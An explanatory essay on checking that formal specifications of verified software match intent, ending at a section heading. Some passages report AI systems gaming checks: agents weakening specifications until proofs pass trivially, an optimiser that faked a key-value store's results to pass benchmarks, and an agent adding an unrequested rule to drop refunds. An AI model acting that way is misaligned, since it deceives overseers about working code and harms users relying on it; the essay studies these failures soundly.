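# Checking that a verified program's specification says what was intended

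## What a proof leaves unchecked

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a statement of what the program must do, written in a notation precise enough for a machine to process. A second program, the verifier, checks the proof. The proof covers every possible input, whereas testing covers only some. Engineers have built such proofs for real systems, including seL4, the small core of an operating system.

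The intent is what the author or user wants the program to do, whether or not anybody wrote it down. The requirement states that intent in ordinary language, such as "sort this list", and somebody writes the specification from it. The verifier receives only the program and the specification, so it cannot detect that the specification doesn't match the requirement or the intent. This problem is old, but it matters more now that language models write specifications as well as code.

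### Preconditions, postconditions and proofs

The specification of a single routine usually has two parts. The precondition is what it assumes of the inputs, and the postcondition is what it promises of the outputs. Together with the program they make a statement of the form

{P} program {Q}

This means that if P is true before the program runs, and the program finishes, then Q is true afterwards. Hoare introduced this notation, with slightly different punctuation, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969).

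Hoare's own example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The program sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0. While y is no greater than r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. All numbers are whole and non-negative. There is no precondition, and the postcondition is that x = r + y × q, with r smaller than y. The proof uses a statement that every pass through the loop preserves, x = r + y × q. It holds at the start, because r is x and q is 0. Each pass takes one y away from r and adds one y to the product, so the sum stays the same. The loop stops only when r is smaller than y, which proves the postcondition without testing the program on any numbers.

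If y is 0, subtracting it never makes r smaller, so the program runs forever. The theorem is still true because it concerns only runs that finish. Hoare pointed out this limitation and called the property he had proved necessary but not sufficient for correctness. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, also requires a proof that the program finishes. It would reject this program without the precondition that y is greater than 0.

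Few people now write such proofs line by line. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes how Verus, a verifier for Rust, translates a program through several intermediate languages into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. Verus accepts the program if the solver can prove the formulas.

### A specification for sorting

Suppose a program must sort a list of whole numbers into ascending order. A first attempt at a specification might have only one postcondition, that no number in the output is greater than the one after it. *IronSpec*, by Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, describes this as a mistake that many newcomers to verification make. Given the input [1, 6, 7, 2], a program could return [1, 42, 100] and satisfy the postcondition. It could also ignore its input and always return an empty list, which has no two numbers out of order. The verifier correctly accepts that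 program because it meets its specification.

The fix is to add a second postcondition requiring the output to have the same elements as the input, each occurring as many times as it does in the input. Without the requirement on counts, [1, 2] would be an acceptable output for [2, 1, 2]. With both postconditions, the only output allowed for [1, 6, 7, 2] is [1, 2, 6, 7].

Suppose the author had chosen a simpler way to relate the output to the input and required them to be equal. For the input [1, 6, 7, 2], the output would have to be both sorted and identical to the input, which is impossible. A correct sorting routine would fail verification, and the developer might spend a long time looking for the fault in the code or the proof.

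Sets make the two kinds of mistake exact. Let a behaviour be an input together with the output that a program gives for it. Call W the set of behaviours that the user wants or would accept, and A the set that the specification allows. The specification is too weak if A contains a behaviour outside W, and too strong if W contains a behaviour outside A. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses a matching pair of terms for the corresponding virtues:

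- Soundness: the specification accepts every correct behaviour (W ⊆ A).
- Completeness: the specification rejects every incorrect behaviour (A ⊆ W).

A specification that is too weak is incomplete, and one that is too strong is unsound. Logicians also call a verifier sound when it accepts no false proof, but that doesn't affect whether the specification is good. For a sorting program, the specification "the output is in order" is sound but incomplete, while "the output is in order and equal to the input" is complete but unsound. The specification "each number is strictly smaller than the next" has both faults, because it allows the empty list as the output for any input and forbids the right answer for [2, 2].

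Strengthening a precondition, unlike strengthening a postcondition, weakens the specification, because the specification does not constrain what the program does on inputs that the precondition excludes. If the repaired sorting specification also had the precondition "the list has at most one element", a program that returns its input unchanged would satisfy it. In the extreme case, every program satisfies the specification, because its precondition is impossible to meet or its postcondition requires nothing.

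A failed proof often reveals that a specification is too strong, as happened here, but a specification that is too weak makes the proof easier and causes no failure.

### The trusted base

The specification is part of the trusted base, which is everything that a proof takes for granted. For the seL4 kernel, *What the Proofs Assume* lists the other trusted items, including about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code for ARM processors, some 1,200 lines of start-up code, hardware that works as its makers describe, and attached devices that do not overwrite the kernel's memory. The developers also assume that their proof checker is right about this particular proof and that the underlying logic is consistent, though they advise worrying about the other items first. The trusted base usually includes the compiler, which turns source code into machine code, but seL4's excludes it for some processors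 because a separate tool verifies its output. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an account of security software that AI agents wrote and proved in the language SPARK, lists an ordinary, unverified compiler among the remaining risks.

Engineers can reduce much of what a proof leaves unchecked by verifying the start-up code or checking the compiled program directly. It is harder to do this for the specification, as seL4 shows. Its developers first proved that the code meets a detailed specification of the kernel's functions. They later proved that this specification implies several security properties, which are shorter and closer to what a user cares about. Somebody still has to judge whether those properties say what was intended, and the developers acknowledge on the seL4 site that users may expect behaviour that no proved property captures.

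A proof also doesn't check whether the engineers' assumptions about the outside world are true. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) distinguish two gaps. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they have recorded, and the model gap is the difference between the environment the engineers assumed and the real one. In October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack because its radar had picked up the rising moon. Smith (1985) argued in *The Limits of Correctness* that a proof would probably not have helped, because any specification would have rested on the designers' model of the world, which left out the moon.

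### Why only the user can confirm intent

The standard names for the two tasks, verification and validation, come from Boehm (1984), *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* gives his formulation, in which validation means answering "am I building the right product?" and verification means answering "am I building the product right?" A proof is part of verification, while checking whether the specification matches the intent is validation.

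Smith wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency", because he thought "correctness" was a misleading name for what a proof establishes. A proof shows that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, are compatible. He imagined a program for splitting a number C into two factors, with the specification A × B = C. Given 14, the proved program returns 1 and 14. The specification's writer then adds that neither factor may be 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14.

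*claimcheck*, by Amster, Baker and colleagues, has a larger collection of such cases, with 182 pairs of a requirement and a Dafny specification that do not match. The program passes verification in every case. These cases show how little a successful proof reveals about such errors, but not how common the errors are, because the benchmark they came from includes only defects of this sort.

An algorithm cannot do the validation alone, because it would need the intent as input, and somebody would first have to write the intent down. The result would be another requirement or specification, and somebody would have to check whether it matches the intent. More computing power does not remove this need. Machines can sometimes prove two specifications equivalent, but that helps validate one only if somebody has already accepted the other.

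Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, treat the user's intent as the set of all programs the user would accept. The specification defines another set. A program is correct if it belongs to the user's set, but there is no direct way to test that. It may not even be possible for a computer to list the set's members. Their example is the request "create a file at /some/path", which leaves out the file's contents, owner and permissions. The user probably has views on some of these and has never thought about others.

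Some requirements are also hard to state formally. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), from the newsletter Computer Things, discusses proofs about a small routine that pads text with extra characters so that it lines up. The proofs concern the length of the text, under some definition of length, but users want the text to look aligned. That depends on the font, so it is hard to see how anyone would write it as a formula.

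Krentsel and colleagues consider two ways around the difficulty. One is to record the user's verdict on every possible run of the program, but there are too many runs, much of what people want is tacit, and they change their minds when they see results. The other is to train a predictor on the user's past verdicts, but two predictors that agree on every recorded case might disagree on the next. This objection rules out certainty, but a predictor could still be useful if it were right most of the time. The only way to find out would be to compare its answers with the user's.

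They allow an exception for closed problems. If all anyone wants from an 8-bit adder is the sum of its two inputs modulo 256, a specification can state that exactly, and both gaps close. But this exception depends on someone with authority having decided that timing, power consumption and heat do not count.

"The user is the final authority" means only that no other source could overrule the user about what the user wants. It doesn't make the user a good judge of a specification. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or discarding every number that occurs twice, which gives [1, 3, 4]. The English allows both, but the person who asked can tell at a glance which result they wanted. The same person may be unable to tell whether a page of logical formulas says what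 they meant. It may also be unclear whom to ask. Smith traced the people involved in a weapons system from the public, who want peace, down to a technician who must tell a two-volt signal from a four-volt one, and wondered whose intent was supposed to matter.

### When one model writes the specification, the code and the proof

When a programmer writes code from an understanding of the requirement, the program is a second record of the intent, alongside the specification. If the two disagree, the proof may fail and somebody investigates. Despite his doubts, Smith valued verification because trying to prove a program correct exposes muddled thinking. This check is much weaker when one language model writes the specification, code and proof. A model that misreads "remove duplicates" can write a postcondition for the wrong meaning, code to match, and a valid proof that the two agree.

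Models can also add requirements that nobody asked for. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an agent that adds a rule to silently drop duplicate refund requests. A specification containing that rule is too strong because it forbids payments the business wants to make, but the proof still succeeds because the code implements the same rule.

Pressure to get a proof accepted can also weaken the specification, because a weaker one is easier to prove. A programmer hired to write a sorting routine would not submit one that returns an empty list, but an automatic search might if the specification allowed it. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* lists among its threats an agent that weakens a specification until it is trivial. Krentsel and colleagues describe a similar case that involved tests instead of proofs. An optimiser was set to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that returns whatever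 a client saved under a given name. It reported a sixfold gain and passed every correctness test. But no one had written down that the store must keep the values it was given, and the optimiser had stopped storing them and instead regenerated the benchmark's predictable values on demand.

Verified code written by a model can still miss the requirement. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) built a system in which agents running on one model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote specifications, code and proofs in Dafny and then translated the result into Rust. On two sets of programming exercises, 11.48 and 14.82 percent of the verified programs failed tests that the agents had not seen, even though they had passed the examples in the task descriptions. Faulty tests or translation errors could account for some of these failures. But the hidden tests catch only the errors they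 exercise, and short exercises are probably easier to specify than ordinary software.

Krentsel and colleagues argue that adding more models as reviewers helps less than one might hope, because reviewers who work from the same documents start with the same omissions. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, agents write all the code and proofs, and a specification enters the trusted base only after a human has reviewed it. *The Prover Is the Judge* describes a similar division of labour, in which an agent writes the specification and a person reviews it against the published standard. People who used to write specifications now review ones written by machines, and the remaining risk is "a correct proof of a wrong specification".

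## Specification errors found in verified software

Verified software had specification errors well before language models began writing it. Verification specialists made some of these errors, and in the best-known cases outsiders found the errors by testing the software, reading it closely or looking for ways to attack it.

The documented failures fall into three kinds:

- Wrong specification: somebody wrote a condition for the property they cared about, but the condition means something else.
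- Missing specification: nobody wrote the condition at all.
- Fault elsewhere in the trusted base: the specification may be right, but another part, such as a build tool or the network code, does not behave as assumed.

A careful reader is more likely to spot a wrong condition in a specification than a missing one, because a missing condition has no text to read. Even a perfect specification does not protect against a broken build tool.

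Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found examples of all three. They spent more than eight months studying three research prototypes that run across several machines: IronFleet and Verdi, which keep identical copies of a service on several servers, and Chapar, a key-value store. They found 16 bugs by reading the code and specifications, simulating network and disk faults, and checking whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others.

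| Location | Bugs | Systems | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet 1, Chapar 1 | Faulty programs could pass verification |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet 3 | Two let faulty programs pass; one stopped the prover from running |
| Unverified surrounding code | 11 | Verdi 8, Chapar 3 | Crashes, lost data and wrong results |

### Wrong specifications

Chapar is meant to guarantee causal consistency, which means that anyone who sees the effect of an update can also see the update. Its developers checked this with a small example in which one client uploads a photo and then posts the word "Uploaded". A second client reads the post and, if it finds that word, fetches the photo. The example then checked that the post was not empty, when it should have checked that the photo was not empty. This check could never fail, because the client had just read "Uploaded" in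 the post, and the example contained no other check of causal consistency. Replacing one variable name fixed the error.

A similar mistake affected software that handled real money. Notional Finance runs a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain through smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move users' funds. Before it allows a loan, the contract adds up the borrower's collateral, the assets that secure the loan. It recorded an account's currencies in two places, a slot for one special currency and a list of the others, and it counted the contents of both. Immunefi's *Notional Double Counting Free Collateral Bugfix Review* describes how an attacker could have exploited this:

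1. Choose any currency, such as ether, as the special one.
2. Deposit a second currency, such as DAI, which the contract adds to the list.
3. Change the special currency to DAI. The contract puts DAI in the slot but fails to remove it from the list.

The contract then counted the DAI twice as collateral, so a deposit of 100 supported as much borrowing as a deposit of 200 should have. An outside researcher reported the flaw in January 2022 through Immunefi, a company that runs bug bounty programs, and showed on a local copy of the blockchain that an attacker could take all 26.2 million DAI in that market. Notional disabled the function in under an hour, lost no funds and paid a reward of a million dollars plus some of its own tokens.

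Three firms had already audited Notional's code. According to Notional's *Critical Bug Payout Report*, the code had also passed a formal check "explicitly designed to detect this particular vulnerability", but the check was constructed wrongly. Goldweber and colleagues explain that part of the specification was vacuous, and cite a post-mortem whose title refers to "a tautological invariant". An invariant is a condition that must hold after every operation. A tautological invariant is true whatever the program does, so this one placed no limit on the contract.

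Somebody at Notional or its verifiers had foreseen this exact danger and written a rule against it, so a list of the properties they meant to prove would have looked complete, but the rule's formula was wrong. Like Chapar's check, the rule was true of any program, and software can often detect such a condition without knowing what the author intended.

### Missing specifications

IronFleet's specification had a gap that no such test would reveal, because every condition in the specification constrained the program. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and clients resend requests that seem to have been lost. If the request is to add 1 to a counter, the server should add 1 only once. IronFleet's code did discard duplicates, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the code so that it no longer discarded them, and the program still passed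 verification. They also combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that, after a single request, the counter could hold any value.

IronFleet's developers agreed that the specification left this out, but not that it was an error. They said they had known about it, and that the application running on top of IronFleet could discard duplicates itself. They also disagreed with Fonseca and colleagues about the meaning of linearizability, the property IronFleet aims to provide. Linearizability means roughly that a group of servers behaves like one server handling requests one at a time, and the developers did not understand it to cover duplicates. Fonseca and colleagues replied that applications generally expect a library of this kind to carry out each request exactly once. The developers added a comment to the source code in response to make the limit clear.

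The specification of CompCert, a verified compiler for the C language, also lacked a condition. CompCert's proof is meant to show that the machine code behaves as the C program does, so it relies on formal definitions of both C and the processor's instructions. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They used differential testing, which meant compiling each program with several compilers, running the compiled versions and comparing their outputs. Each program was designed to have only one correct result under the C standard, so if two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong.

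Two of the bugs found in CompCert made it generate invalid instructions for PowerPC processors. In one example, an instruction was meant to reserve 44,432 bytes of memory, but that number was too large for the instruction's signed 16-bit field. CompCert's formal definition of PowerPC did not limit the size of this number, because CompCert's developers assumed that the assembler, which runs next, would reject one that was too large. The assembler did reject it, so these bugs did not produce a faulty program.

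Some bugs can be classed either as a missing specification or as a fault elsewhere in the trusted base. In Verdi, a function generated from verified code ran out of stack memory and crashed when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others. Fonseca and colleagues count this among the bugs in the surrounding code, but calling it a missing specification would be equally reasonable, since no proved property limited the function's memory use.

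### Faults elsewhere in the trusted base

The most alarming bug in the verification tools was in NuBuild, the program that ran Dafny on each of IronFleet's files and read its output. If the prover crashed, Dafny printed its usual summary and then an error message, but NuBuild stopped reading after the summary and treated the file as verified, even if it contained a plainly false assertion. The copy of IronFleet that developers downloaded triggered this bug because it combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, which kept the prover from starting. Another bug caused Dafny to report that it had found no errors when a user interrupted the verifier on Linux or macOS. Neither bug was in the part of the tools that checks proofs.

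Most of the 11 bugs in the surrounding code caused servers to crash or hang, and some lost or corrupted data. Verdi regularly saved a copy of its state to disk, but it erased the old copy before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates through UDP, which can lose or repeat messages. A repeated message could overwrite a newer value with an older one. These are cases of what Krentsel and colleagues call the model gap.

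CompCert had six bugs of this kind in its unverified front end, which processes the C source before the verified stages begin. Unlike the PowerPC bugs, these caused the compiler to silently produce wrong programs. In one case, a function tested whether −1 was less than or equal to an expression that can only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but the compiled function returned false. Partly in response to these bug reports, CompCert's main developer extended the verified part of the compiler to cover the rules involved.

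The proofs did protect the parts they covered. Yang and colleagues found bugs in the optimisation stages of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's after about six years of processor time. Their test generator, Csmith, could not produce programs with strings, recursion or floating-point numbers, so this result covers only part of C. Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in the three verified systems' implementations of the protocols that keep servers in agreement, whereas a year of bug reports from four unverified systems included 12 such mistakes. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems have far more features and users, but they conclude that verification made the protocol code more reliable.

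Verified code can violate a property that somebody meant to prove only if the code is wrong and the specification or the verifier is also wrong in a way that hides the error. IronFleet had a gap in its specification but correct code, so the gap did not harm its users. At Notional, both mistakes occurred together. A weak specification can therefore go unnoticed for years, until somebody changes the code, and there are probably more weak specifications than known failures.

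### How often specifications are too weak

Nobody has measured how common these errors are across verified software, but partial counts exist. Goldweber and colleagues found ten specification errors in six verified systems. In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) made small deliberate changes to the code of 794 Dafny programs and ran the verifier again. If a changed program, called a mutant, still passes, the specification may be too weak to detect the change, or the change may not affect what the program does. They examined 284 of the passing mutants and identified five weak specifications, about one per 241 lines of code.

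One of their examples is a program that finds the elements two arrays share. Its specification doesn't require the result to include all of them, so an empty list always satisfies it, just as an empty list satisfied the first attempt at a sorting specification.

The specifications used to test language models have similar faults. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) assembled 12,504 formal specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean (a language for writing programs and mathematical proofs). "Vericoding" is their name for having a model write both the code and the proof from a specification. Language models produced many of the specifications by translating them from ordinary-language descriptions or from another formal language. The researchers read five randomly chosen successful solutions for each combination of language and source. In this sample, roughly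 9 percent of the specifications were too weak, and another 15 percent were poor translations.

These errors remained even though a language model had already compared the translations with their originals, partly to catch postconditions that had become trivial. Many of the weak Verus specifications came from bad translation, while some in Lean were already weak in the original source. In Dafny, models gave trivial solutions to weak specifications, and the verifier correctly accepted them. Bursuc and colleagues note that a faulty specification still makes a valid task, though not the intended one. At least one model solved 82 percent of the Dafny tasks, but that score counts any trivial solutions to weak specifications.

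The percentages are only a rough guide. With eight or nine sources per language, the researchers read at most about 125 solutions, so the 9 percent represents about ten specifications. They also sampled every source equally, although one Dafny source had 58 tasks and another had 603. They looked only at tasks that a model had solved. Weak specifications are probably overrepresented because they are easier to satisfy. A specification too strong for any program to meet would never appear in the sample.

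### Six views on how to check a specification

Researchers and engineers have proposed six main ways to catch such errors. Some think people can read a specification and approve it, while others would test it as they would test a program. A third proposal is to have a language model translate the specification back into plain language, so that somebody can compare the result with the requirement. A fourth is to compare a verified model of the software with the system that runs in production. Some argue that different people should write the specification and the code, so that one misunderstanding does not affect both. Others argue that intent takes shape only through questions and revision, so there may be no settled intent to check against at the start. Proponents disagree about how well people judge formal specifications, whether specifications stay small enough to read, and whether automatic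 scores measure intent.

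## The view that people can read and approve the specification

Most teams check a specification by reading it. They argue that a specification is much shorter than the program and its proof, and states what the program must do, not how. A machine checks the rest, so careful people need to read only the specification. Goldweber and colleagues attribute this argument to the developers of IronFleet, among others.

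*IronFleet* (2015) describes the system's specification as "high-level" and "centralized". The specification models one imaginary machine that handles requests in order, while the real servers exchange messages over an unreliable network. The proof matches whatever the servers do to steps of the imaginary machine, an approach that Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues call state-machine refinement in a later article on the system. A reviewer can therefore read the specification and skip the message handling.

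The main thing a reviewer of seL4 can skip is the proof. Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that the 2009 version had 8,700 lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof. seL4's developers later proved security properties that further reduce how much the reviewer has to read.

Manos Kapritsos, who worked on IronFleet, later co-wrote *IronSpec*, in which Goldweber and colleagues call it impractical to rely on reading alone.

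### The argument for AI-written code

Kleppmann, a computer scientist, applies the argument to code from language models. It doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject it. Kleppmann argues that once models can prove their own code correct, people could use it without reading it, just as programmers don't read the machine code a compiler produces. Kleppmann accepts that somebody with expertise must still decide whether the proved properties are the ones people care about. The comparison with compilers therefore holds only for people who can read a specification as easily as programmers read source code.

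Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, adds a security argument in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). An attacker who tampers with a model could plant flaws too subtle for reviewers or tests to find. De Moura argues that a specification is the defence because it "defines what 'correct' means independently of the AI that produced the code". That is true only if a person wrote the specification or checked it carefully.

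De Moura also suggests making specifications easier to read by using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. The user and a model write the slow program together, and the model then writes a fast one and proves that the two always give the same result. For sorting, the slow program could repeatedly pick out the smallest remaining number.

ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) has a good example of a readable specification. The blog's author built a simple decompressor for Zstandard, a compression format, and had language models prove a theorem about one of its functions in about 20 minutes. The theorem concerns a table of states. Each state stands for one symbol, such as a letter, and determines how many bits to read to find the next state. If the function that builds the table returns one, the theorem guarantees that:

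- the table has the right size;
- each symbol has as many states as its probability requires;
- every state leads only to valid states;
- for each symbol in use and each possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there.

Each condition is easy to understand, but together they don't fix the order of the states. A program could shuffle the table's rows and still satisfy all four, but it would then decode ordinary Zstandard files wrongly. A function that never returned a table would satisfy the theorem too. The author's unit tests, which use three sample tables from the Zstandard standard, should catch both faults. Someone who read only the theorem would have to notice that a condition was missing.

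### What a reviewer must read

Yanahama and Sannai (2026), in *Lean Atlas*, describe a tool that works out the reading list for a Lean theorem. The reviewer must read:

- the statement of the theorem;
- every definition that the statement uses, and every definition that those use in turn;
- every axiom, meaning anything the project assumes without proof.

The reviewer can skip the proofs because Lean's kernel, the small program that checks them, has already confirmed that they are valid. Lean (2026) lists independent kernels, written in several languages, that can check them again. But no kernel can check whether a definition matches its name. If somebody defined "sorted" to compare only the first two numbers in a list, a theorem that "the output is sorted" would look right but mean very little. Yanahama and Sannai give the example of formalising 3/2 = 1.5 without saying what kind of number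 is meant. Lean assumes whole numbers, for which division rounds down, so the statement becomes 3/2 = 1, which is provable.

The tool cut the list from 227 items to 14 for one theorem about Brownian motion, a model of random movement. In three projects consisting mostly of proofs, it removed 94 to 99 percent of the items on average. It removed only 27.3 percent in a project on a digital signature scheme, where the theorems depended mainly on definitions. Software specifications may often resemble the signature project, because they have to define their own data formats and states. The tool also leaves out Lean's standard library and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, on the assumption that their definitions are right.

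Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on. *A fully Lean-verified quadratic lower bound on the border determinantal complexity* (2026) describes a script that runs this check on the project's main results and rejects any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. A reviewer must also know that the project proved the statement they approved. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) handles this by collecting the main theorems and the project's definitions for them in one 170-line file. A tool called comparator then confirms that the finished proof proves the statement in that file, even if someone has written code to deceive the checker.

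The reviewer then compares the formal statement with the requirement. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem* (2026) has a checklist for this comparison that includes extra assumptions, weakened conclusions and changed quantifiers ("for every" and "there exists"). For example, "every request has a time limit within which it gets an answer" is much weaker than "there is one time limit within which every request gets an answer". Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, report an error of this kind in Flyspeck, a carefully run project that proved a conjecture about packing spheres. The formal statement allowed a constant to differ between packings, but the intended theorem needed a single constant for all of them.

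A specification can be short and still need a reader with rare expertise. Kallel and El Louadi measured the Lean files that OpenAI published in August 2026 with ten new results in mathematics and computer science. The statements that a person must read made up 0.263 percent of the material, but they contained 218 definitions written for the project. One result, about the difficulty of a computing problem, came with its own definitions of a Turing machine and the class NP, and its meaning depends on both. Few people know both the subject and Lean well enough to check such definitions. The project's own records list its review status as "agent-reviewed".

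### Reading the theorem about lean-zip

lean-zip is a compression library in Lean that supports the same formats as zlib, a C library in very wide use. Kim Morrison, of the organisation that develops Lean, ran the project, and Anthropic's Claude wrote the code and proofs. CC (2026), in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*, counts about 660 sessions with Claude and 653 merged changes between February and April 2026.

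In simplified notation, the main theorem in de Moura's article is

size(data) < 2³⁰ ⟹ decompress(compress(data, level)) = ok(data)

In words, if the data is smaller than 1 GiB (2³⁰ bytes), then compressing it at any level and decompressing the result returns the original data without an error. This is a strong guarantee against losing data, but several kinds of bad program would also satisfy the theorem:

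- a program that compresses nothing, with both functions returning their input unchanged;
- a program that uses a private format, so that no other software can read its files;
- a program that crashes or returns nonsense when somebody gives it a damaged or malicious file, since the theorem covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed;
- a program that takes a year to compress a photograph.

De Moura explains that nobody intended the 1 GiB limit. It came from a bound that Claude had put on the number of steps so that it could complete the proof. A later version of the theorem, for the underlying DEFLATE format, replaces the fixed limit with a maximum output size that the caller chooses.

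The project also proved that data survives compression and decompression in the raw DEFLATE and gzip formats, but a program that copied its input would also satisfy those theorems. The evidence that lean-zip implements the real formats comes mostly from zlib's existing test suite, which lean-zip passed before Claude proved the theorems. De Moura also describes work on a faster version, with a proof that it matches the readable one. The readable version would then serve as the specification, and a reviewer could compare it with the published standard for the format.

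Even experts describe the theorem loosely. CC prints the later version, which has an adjustable limit, but explains it as covering inputs under 1 GiB. The blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond! calls decompression "exactly the inverse of compression", but the theorem doesn't guarantee that compressing a decompressed file gives back the original compressed file. In his slides for *Lean* (2026), de Moura says that the AI "proved the code correct". These are summaries, not formal reviews, but many users will read only a summary.

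A reviewer must also check which code the theorem covers. In kim-em's *lean-zip*, the theorem is about ZlibEncode.compress and ZlibDecode.decompressSingle, but the examples in the README call Zlib.compress and Zlib.decompress. lean-zip also gave access to the original C library, which the theorem does not cover.

### Fuzzing lean-zip

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, published on To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes how its author had a Claude agent attack the verified program lean-zip in April 2026. The author first removed the theorems, the documentation and the links to the C library, so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code had been verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, feeding the program huge numbers of altered or malformed inputs to see whether it failed. It also used tools that detect memory errors and wrote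 48 hostile files based on known weaknesses in zlib.

In 105,823,818 runs, the agent found no memory fault in the verified code. It did find two bugs elsewhere:

- **Archive reader:** A ZIP file of 156 bytes could state that its contents took up several exabytes. lean-zip believed this, tried to reserve that much memory and crashed. The project had no theorems about the archive reader.
- **Lean's runtime:** To store n bytes, the runtime, which supports every running Lean program, reserves n + 24 bytes. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes and may write far more into them. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

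Both bugs were outside the theorem, so reading it more carefully would not have revealed them. A reviewer could have found the first by asking which parts of the library had no theorems. The second was in the trusted base.

The clean result for the verified code is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the specification is good. Lean prevents many memory errors even in unverified code, so the theorems may be only part of the reason for the result. The fuzzers tested for crashes and memory faults, so a library that compressed nothing would have passed.

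### Building a specification in traceable steps

One way to make reading easier is to build the specification in small steps, so that a reviewer can match each part to a phrase in the requirement. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, do this with a system called VeriSpecGen. Suppose the requirement is to find the most frequent element in a list. The system works as follows:

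1. A language model splits the requirement into single points: the list must not be empty, no other element may occur more often than the result, and a rule must settle ties.
2. For each point, the model writes tests of what the specification should accept and reject. The system records which point each test belongs to.
3. The model writes the specification in Lean, ideally with one clause per point, and Lean's automatic tools try to prove that it gives the right verdict on each test.
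4. If a test fails, the system looks up the point it belongs to, and the model repairs only that clause.

In one example, the first specification accepted 2 as the answer for [1, 2]. The test failed because of the rule for ties, which the model then corrected. Once all the tests pass, the model writes harder ones to look for missing conditions.

VeriSpecGen scored 86.6 percent with Claude Opus 4.5 on the specification tasks in VERINA, a set of programming problems in Lean. Across several models, it improved on simpler methods by up to 31.8 points. But the system gets the expected answer for each test by running a reference program, which a language model may also have written. If that program settles ties in a way the user doesn't want, the tests will enforce the wrong rule. The list of points helps because it states the rule in plain language, so the user can object to it.

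In *Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026), a model instead starts with an outline that uses named conditions, then defines each condition separately. In one problem, a program must decide whether a single bomb, which destroys every wall in its row and column, can clear a grid. The outline requires a "yes" to come with a valid position that wipes out all the walls, and allows a "no" only if no such position exists. "Valid position" and "wipes out all the walls" each have a short definition. Expecto checks each definition against any examples the user has supplied, even while other definitions are unfinished. If the model wrongly numbers the rows from 0, an example with a bomb at row 1 of a one-row grid exposes the mistake at once.

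On programming problems, Expecto produced 1.2 to 2.8 times as many correct specifications as the methods Lee and Heo compared it with. On Java programs, it produced 3 to 7 times as many specifications that could detect real bugs. Lee and Heo argue that a specification's named parts also make it easier for people to compare it with their intent. That is plausible, but these figures don't measure whether readers notice incorrect specifications.

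### A specification language close to English

Councilman and colleagues designed a specification language that people can read without knowing how to program. Their system, Astrogator, checks programs in Ansible, a language for setting up remote computers from a central machine. The user approves a formal query in the specification language, and Astrogator then checks whether a program written by a language model satisfies it.

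The request "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b" doesn't say which computer each path is on. Councilman and colleagues meant both to be on the remote computer, but all six models they tried wrote only programs that copied from the controller. A formal query has to settle this, as in

copy files with glob="*.war" from remote /tmp to controller /backup

The language also hides details that users may not know. A user can write "install numpy", and Astrogator looks up the right package name for each operating system in a hand-built knowledge base. That knowledge base is therefore part of the trusted base. If a program relies on something the query doesn't specify, such as that a certain user account exists, Astrogator reports the assumption so that the user can accept or reject it.

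Councilman and colleagues tested Astrogator on 1,260 programs that six models wrote for 21 tasks. They used tests to decide which programs were correct, except for one task, whose programs they checked by hand.

| Programs | Total | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 334 | 277 (83%) | 57 (17%) |
| Incorrect | 926 | 70 (8%) | 856 (92%) |

Many of the wrongly rejected programs failed because the knowledge base allowed only one answer where several would work. Of the 70 wrongly accepted programs, 61 would have worked under some extra assumption. Astrogator accepted 49 incorrect programs for the task of copying a file on the remote computer, mostly because copying from the controller would give the right result if the controller's copy had the same contents. Astrogator reports such assumptions, so a user who read them could still reject these programs. However, Councilman and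 colleagues wrote all the queries themselves, so the results measure how well the verifier works rather than how well users read.

Seven of the accepted programs show a risk of making a formal language look like English. One task was to create a file if it did not exist, and some programs overwrote the file even when it did. Most people would take the request to mean that an existing file should be left unchanged. In Astrogator's language, the "if" covered only the case where the file was missing, and the verifier treated overwriting an existing file as an optional extra.

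## The view that specifications should be tested like programs

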